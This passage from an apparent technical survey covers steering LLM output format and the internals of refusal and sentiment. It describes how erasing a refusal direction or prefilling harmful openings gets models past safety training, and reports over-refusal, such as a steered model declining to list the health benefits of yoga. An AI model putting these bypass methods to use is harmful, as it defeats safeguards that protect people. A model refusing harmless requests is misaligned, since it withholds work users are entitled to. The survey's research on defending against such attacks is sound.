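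Adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt gave 67.07%, which suggests that a single early token can set this format for a whole response. Xie chose a different sparse-autoencoder feature for each requirement. The best single feature for JSON reached 43.9%, and the features for letter case did better. The lower-case feature scored nearly as high as the difference of means (92.22% against 95.56%), and the capitals feature scored higher (81.61% against 65.52%). For most languages, the two methods were about equal.

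### Lengths and keywords

A length limit applies to the whole response, but a sentence from the middle of a short answer may look the same as one from a long answer. Stolfo and colleagues built a direction from instructions such as "Be concise". On one request for a movie plot, steering strengths of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 gave answers of 324, 228, 203, 81 and 23 words. On other prompts, the direction also helped the model keep to a maximum number of sentences. But raising the strength makes answers tend to be shorter without counting words, so an answer can still exceed a strict limit by a word.

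A single token can satisfy an instruction to include a word, but a ban on a word applies at every token. Xie found almost the same active features with and without an instruction to include a word, which left no distinct features to use for steering. Stolfo and colleagues instead built a new vector for each word from just 20 prompts, and the model then used the word more often.

The first attempt at banning words used vectors built from instructions to avoid a word, but these often made the word more likely, perhaps because such instructions have to mention it. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked much better. In one example, the model wrote "steps" despite an instruction not to use "step", and steering removed the word.

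### Combined and conflicting formats

Users often want several things at once, such as a short answer in French. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train one input vector for each requirement. They add this vector to the end of the prompt as an extra token, called a steering token. Training adjusts only the vector, until the model's next-token probabilities resemble those it gives after a written instruction. To combine two requirements, they place a separate vector, trained on pairs of requirements, between the two steering tokens.

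The tests combined requirements on language, length, letter case and number of sentences. A response counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. "New" combinations include a requirement that was not used in training the "and" vector.

| Method | Two familiar requirements | Two, new combination | Three, new combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
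| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Both together | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Activation steering | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

These results support the idea that language and letter case persist through a response, since a few vectors in the prompt controlled all of it. Steering tokens did not always do better than written instructions, however. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they did slightly worse on their own, though using both raised accuracy on new three-part combinations from 40.2% to 52.9%. With three requirements, order also mattered more for steering tokens than for written instructions.

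The near-zero scores for activation steering are weak evidence about the method in general. Its outputs were broken text, with an average quality of 1.1 out of 5, which suggests that the settings were unsuitable. Stolfo and colleagues used steering to improve compliance with two requirements at once by adding each vector at a different layer.

Requirements can also contradict each other, for instance when a developer's system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed the system prompt in only 10% of such conflicts. Before the model wrote anything, a probe at the last prompt token predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the wording style.

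They then steered the model toward following the system prompt in four conflicts: JSON or prose, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the opening word. They fitted one probe direction per conflict and averaged the four. Steering with the average raised compliance from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent outputs. At a slightly lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while none of the four individual directions exceeded 26%.

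A direction fitted to all four conflicts together separated the outcomes best but raised compliance to only 15.6%. Compliance improved for both opening words, but in the JSON and tense conflicts it improved only one way and stayed near zero the other way. A developer who wants to enforce a particular format therefore has to test that format, because a good average across formats can hide a failure on one of them.

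Balp-Straffon and colleagues counted only coherent outputs because incoherent text can pass a format check. At one setting, 27.6% of outputs appeared to follow the system prompt even though 98.3% were repetition loops.

### A JSON answer with one missing bracket

Suppose a 500-token JSON answer contains this fragment:

`{"items": [1, 2, "total": 3}`

The list is missing its closing square bracket after the 2. If a format probe gives every correct token a score of 1 and the faulty one 0, the average is 0.998. Almost any excerpt also looks like valid JSON, but a parser will reject the whole answer.

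The faulty token is also hard to identify. The model went wrong when it wrote a comma where the bracket belonged, but the text could still have become valid, since "total" could have been the next item in the list. The error becomes certain only at the colon after "total". A detector can flag the error there, but steering would have to act before the comma. If the missing bracket is the last one in the answer, every token is correct and the model's only mistake is stopping too early.

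High accuracy per token isn't enough for a format like this. If each token has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of breaking the format, 39% of 500-token answers will fail. Getting failures down to 1% requires an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 tokens.

An ordinary parser solves most of this problem exactly. It keeps a list of open brackets, checks that each closing bracket matches the most recent open one, and requires the list to be empty at the end. A developer can run it during generation and block any token that would break the format. In the example, it would block the colon, but the model might then write "total" and 3 as items in the list. The answer would parse but contain the wrong data, so the developer also needs to specify which fields belong where.

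A pooled feature is therefore enough to identify or steer the main language of a response, its letter case, and the general choice between JSON and prose. It can also make answers shorter or longer on average. To detect a stray foreign sentence, a developer needs scores for lines or short windows and a rule for names and quotations. A developer has to check closing brackets, required words and exact limits directly in the text.

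## Refusal and sentiment

Refusal, like output language, seems to be a feature of the whole response. Annotators usually give a reply a single label, refused or complied, and a plain refusal declines throughout. The opening words of a reply often predict its label. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models. The Llama 2 model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the token "I" opens most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers.

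If one token reveals whether the model will refuse, refusal may be a decision made at one point rather than a property spread over the response. Sentiment seems more local, because a reviewer can praise one thing and criticize another in the same sentence.

### A decision before the first word

In a chat model's prompt, the user's request is followed by a few formatting markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the decision to refuse at these markers. They ran 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless requests, and computed a difference of means at every marker in every layer. For each model, they kept the direction that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

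Adding this direction at every token made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, so they evidently rely on it. Arditi and colleagues were cautious about calling it a refusal direction, because it comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones and could just as easily represent "harm" or "danger".

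Qi and colleagues explained why safety training might act mostly on the start of a reply. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(remaining tokens | first token).

Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. The second may then change little, because people rarely write training examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces them itself. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the original models on harmful answers and found that the next-token probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later on.

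The opening words of a reply can also determine whether the model refuses, just as a first word in the wrong language can determine the language of the rest. A Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

The method in *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps this early control but moves it. The model first writes an assessment of the request, then a token that records its decision. The changes from safety training extend across the assessment, peak near the decision token and fade afterwards.

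### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, tested what the refusal direction represents. Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal. The study therefore used the models' mistakes, in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

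At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few tokens later and after the formatting markers, their activations were closer to those of other accepted requests. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

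Steering toward either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request such as making a cake, steering toward harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering toward refusal left it at "No".

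A reader of the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reasonably objected that a model that answers "No" to this question hasn't declined to answer it, so the refusal direction failed to produce a real refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model write words that usually express refusal. This weakens the idea that the direction represents a decision to decline, but supports their main claim that the direction doesn't represent harm.

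The separation also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. They then built the same two directions from the model's replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. At layer 27, each direction from the replies was similar to its counterpart from the prompt, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues' result is therefore unlikely to come only from measuring at two different positions.

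More importantly for monitoring, even when a disguised request doesn't register as harmful inside the model, the model's own answer could still register as harmful while the model is writing it. Chua and colleagues measured this at the token where the signal peaked for each type of prompt, so the result doesn't show that the signal lasts through the answer.

They used the finding to train models to refuse more reliably. On harmful requests, one part of the loss is

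L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the average activation over the first 32 reply tokens and the two directions, and m is a minimum. A similar loss applies to the prompt. Training cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack by a factor of about 4.7 in both of the main models, without more refusals of harmless requests. It also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for some of the gain. And an average over 32 tokens can't respond to harm that begins at token 200.

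Refusal alone may need more than one direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for refusing because the model doesn't know the answer and refusing because the request is unsafe. Steering with either one generally raises the refusal rate, but the reason the model gives depends on the direction. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refusals of harmless requests take more dimensions to describe than refusals of harmful ones, and their direction varies more from layer to layer.

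### Decisions that form during reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so whether they refuse can be settled later, and their first token is much less informative about refusal. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" rise toward the top of the model's predictions in the late layers, whether the model goes on to refuse or comply.

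In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. Four open models wrote five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain varied much less than answers from different chains. They would have varied equally if the models had decided before reasoning, so the reasoning does affect whether they refuse.

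Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended strongly on the chain of thought, and restarted the model after each sentence to find where the decision forms. The first sentence often determined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 out of 1. GPT-OSS-20B's decision formed more gradually. The two models differ in both size and training, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Requests chosen this way also aren't typical.

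The decision can also seem to change at the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to estimate at every token how likely the model was to refuse. In models with weak safety training, this estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the chain of thought. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

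Averaging the refusal score over all tokens would hide this drop almost completely. If the score is 0.9 at 995 tokens and 0.1 at the last five, the average is 0.896, even though the model complies. Yin and colleagues compared the average score before the drop with the score at the end, and trained on the examples where the two differed most. They needed less than 2% of the usual safety data to get a similar improvement.

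They interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses, but the scores may partly measure harmfulness. They trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so the labels didn't separate harmfulness from refusal. The same pattern could appear if a model recognized a request as harmful throughout its reasoning but never intended to refuse it. That would also fit Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that one such model often settles the outcome in its first sentence.

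In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (May 2026) separated the effect of the written reasoning from that of the activations. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 requests that it normally refuses. With the original reasoning held fixed, steering changed the decision less than half as often as when the model wrote new reasoning under the same steering. When the steering stopped but the new reasoning stayed in place, about half of the effect remained.

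For refusal, the effect comes partly from the text and partly from the activations. This differs from Vitenko's experiment on shortening math solutions, in which the altered activations hardly mattered once the text existed. Yang and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model and didn't check which sentences in the reasoning made the difference. But in this model, a direction measured at the end of the prompt clearly doesn't capture the whole decision.

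### Mixed responses

A model can decline one part of a request and answer another, or switch between declining and answering partway through a reply. Suppose a detector scores each token 1 if it is part of a refusal and 0 if it is part of an answer. The table shows five replies of 100 tokens each.

| Reply | Average | First ten tokens | Last ten tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declines throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
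| Declines for 20 tokens, then answers | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers, then declines for 20 tokens | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers, but declines one part in the middle | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a vague answer with no refusal wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second, third and fourth replies all average 0.2, but a developer would want to treat them differently. In the second, the model gives a full answer after a perfunctory objection. In the third, it declines only after giving most of the answer. The fourth may be right, if the part the model declined was the only dangerous one. Reading the beginning and end of each reply distinguishes these three, but can't distinguish the fourth from the fifth.

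In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on only 48.57% of partial refusals, and automatic labeling found 41.67% of them. Definitions also conflict. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) counts a general answer with no usable detail as a form of refusal, even without refusal wording. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology requests, reports partial compliance separately from its main refusal rate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counts a reply as partial compliance if it provides a recognizable part of what the user asked for.

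The same model could therefore have quite different refusal rates under these schemes. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) avoids some of the problem by giving each reply a main label and separately flagging whether it contains both refusal language and a real attempt to answer.

Searching for stock phrases is a crude form of maximum pooling. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained at least one phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a reply that apologized and then complied would count. They also used a second model to check for harmful content, which helps catch such replies. Phrase matching can also miss refusals. In 50 hand-labeled replies from a reasoning model, Yang and colleagues found that it caught only 36% of refusals, while a guard model caught 84%.

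Compliance followed by refusal is the most useful kind of mixed reply for safety, because it means the model can recover from a bad start. Ordinary chat models are poor at recovering. When Qi and colleagues made a Llama 2 chat model continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time. It did so 57.0% of the time when given 40 tokens. They then trained the model on ordinary helpful answers mixed with 256 examples in which a harmful beginning of up to 100 tokens turns abruptly into a refusal. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a small loss in general helpfulness.

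The effect of this training doesn't last indefinitely through a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a Gemma 2 model with similar training refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, depending on the test set. Without that training, it refused at most 1.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues looked for stock phrases in only the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some refusals.

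Their own method inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of its reply. The model then often refuses, as if it were just starting its reply. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens, compared with less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without it.

A linear probe at the inserted markers separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, well above a probe at the last token the model had written. The information was therefore available in the middle of the reply, but a linear probe couldn't easily read it from the latest activation. The method still reads the last token but chooses a better one by inserting it, much as Cunningham and colleagues did by appending a question to their inputs.

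### Sentiment collected at punctuation

The tokens that matter for sentiment are often neutral. As described at the start, Tigges and colleagues erased a sentiment direction from a model's activations as it read one-sentence film reviews, and accuracy fell even when they erased it only at the commas. This table adds the controls and a second measure, the model's preference for the right label over the wrong one.

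| Change to the activations | Loss of accuracy | Loss of preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment direction erased at every token | 38 points | 71% |
| Sentiment direction erased at commas | 18 points | 18% |
| Comma activations replaced by the average comma | 19 points | 17% |
| Random directions erased at every token | under 1 point | under 1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so erasing the direction everywhere removes 76% of the accuracy above chance, and erasing it only at the commas removes 36%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas. That is true for accuracy, but on the other measure the commas account for only about a quarter of the effect. Replacing the whole comma activation did no more damage than erasing the direction from it, which suggests that sentiment is most of what the commas contribute to this task.

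Language models can also store sentiment at neutral words and punctuation. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb in a film review to the word "movie", and later heads read it from there as well as from the original words. In short stories about who likes parties, the larger Pythia-2.8b relied more on sentiment summarized at periods when more irrelevant text came before the question.

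A token's sentiment score also depends on the words around it. In sentences such as "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scores as negative in the first layer of GPT-2 small and as positive by the tenth. The score changed sign this way in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on how the researchers had found the sentiment direction.

All of this evidence comes from small, older models, and the real reviews were single sentences. Newer evidence on emotions suggests the same. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly active where an emotion was relevant.

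### Good food and bad service

Consider the review "The food was superb, but the service was awful." Suppose a sentiment probe scores each token in the first clause +2 and each token in the second −2, and the clauses are equally long.

| Review | Average | Average square | Food clause | Service clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superb food, awful service | 0 | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Awful food, superb service | 0 | 4 | −2 | +2 |
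| A plain description of the restaurant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average makes both opinionated reviews look as neutral as the plain description. Averaging the squares shows that a review contains strong opinions, but not which ones. A last-token reading along one sentiment direction is also a single number, so it can't represent two independent judgments, though the complete activation might contain both.

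*Aspect-based sentiment analysis* gives each aspect of such a review, here the food and the service, its own label. Splitting the text into clauses works for this example but fails for "The food, unlike the service, was superb", where one adjective implies a judgment of both.

The party stories give some evidence that models can keep such judgments separate. One person loves parties and another hates them, and the model completes a sentence about how one of them feels. In Pythia-2.8b, the important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after that person's preference. The model thus stores two summaries in two places and uses the relevant one. A developer might use the same mechanism by ending the input with a question about the service and reading the activation there. This would need testing, because the stories concern two people rather than two aspects of one restaurant.

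The average is still a reasonable measure of how favorable a review is overall, since it balances praise against criticism. Mean pooling did slightly better than a last-token reading on restaurant and business reviews, where the target was a single overall label.

### An early decision and a local quantity

The evidence so far suggests that refusal is more like a decision the model makes early and can revise, while sentiment is more like a local quantity it can summarize. A few opening words can determine a whole refusal, but the sentiment of a review depends on the passages where the reviewer expresses it. A plain refusal passes the tests of coverage, persistence and visibility, though a mixed reply can fail all three.

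For reasoning models, "early" can only mean before the answer, since GPT-OSS-20B often decides gradually over its chain of thought. Partial refusals are also hard to describe as one decision, because a model that declines one of two requests has made at least two decisions, and the second may come in the middle of the reply. Harmfulness, which should inform those decisions, is more like sentiment, because the model can detect it as the harmful text appears.

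The comparison also mixes up reading and writing, because most of the refusal experiments study replies a model writes, while Tigges and colleagues mostly studied reviews a model reads. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, which included writing a positive reply to a negative input, steering only the first few tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. Sentiment may therefore be decided early when the model is writing. Conversely, a model reading someone else's half-refusal has to find where the writer declines.

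A fairer test would study both sentiment and refusal while the model is writing. The model could write a review that praises the food and then criticizes the service, and a reply that answers two harmless questions in turn. A developer would steer only the first few tokens, toward praise in the review and toward refusal in the reply. The model should still criticize the service if sentiment is local even in writing, and it should decline both questions if refusal is a single early decision.
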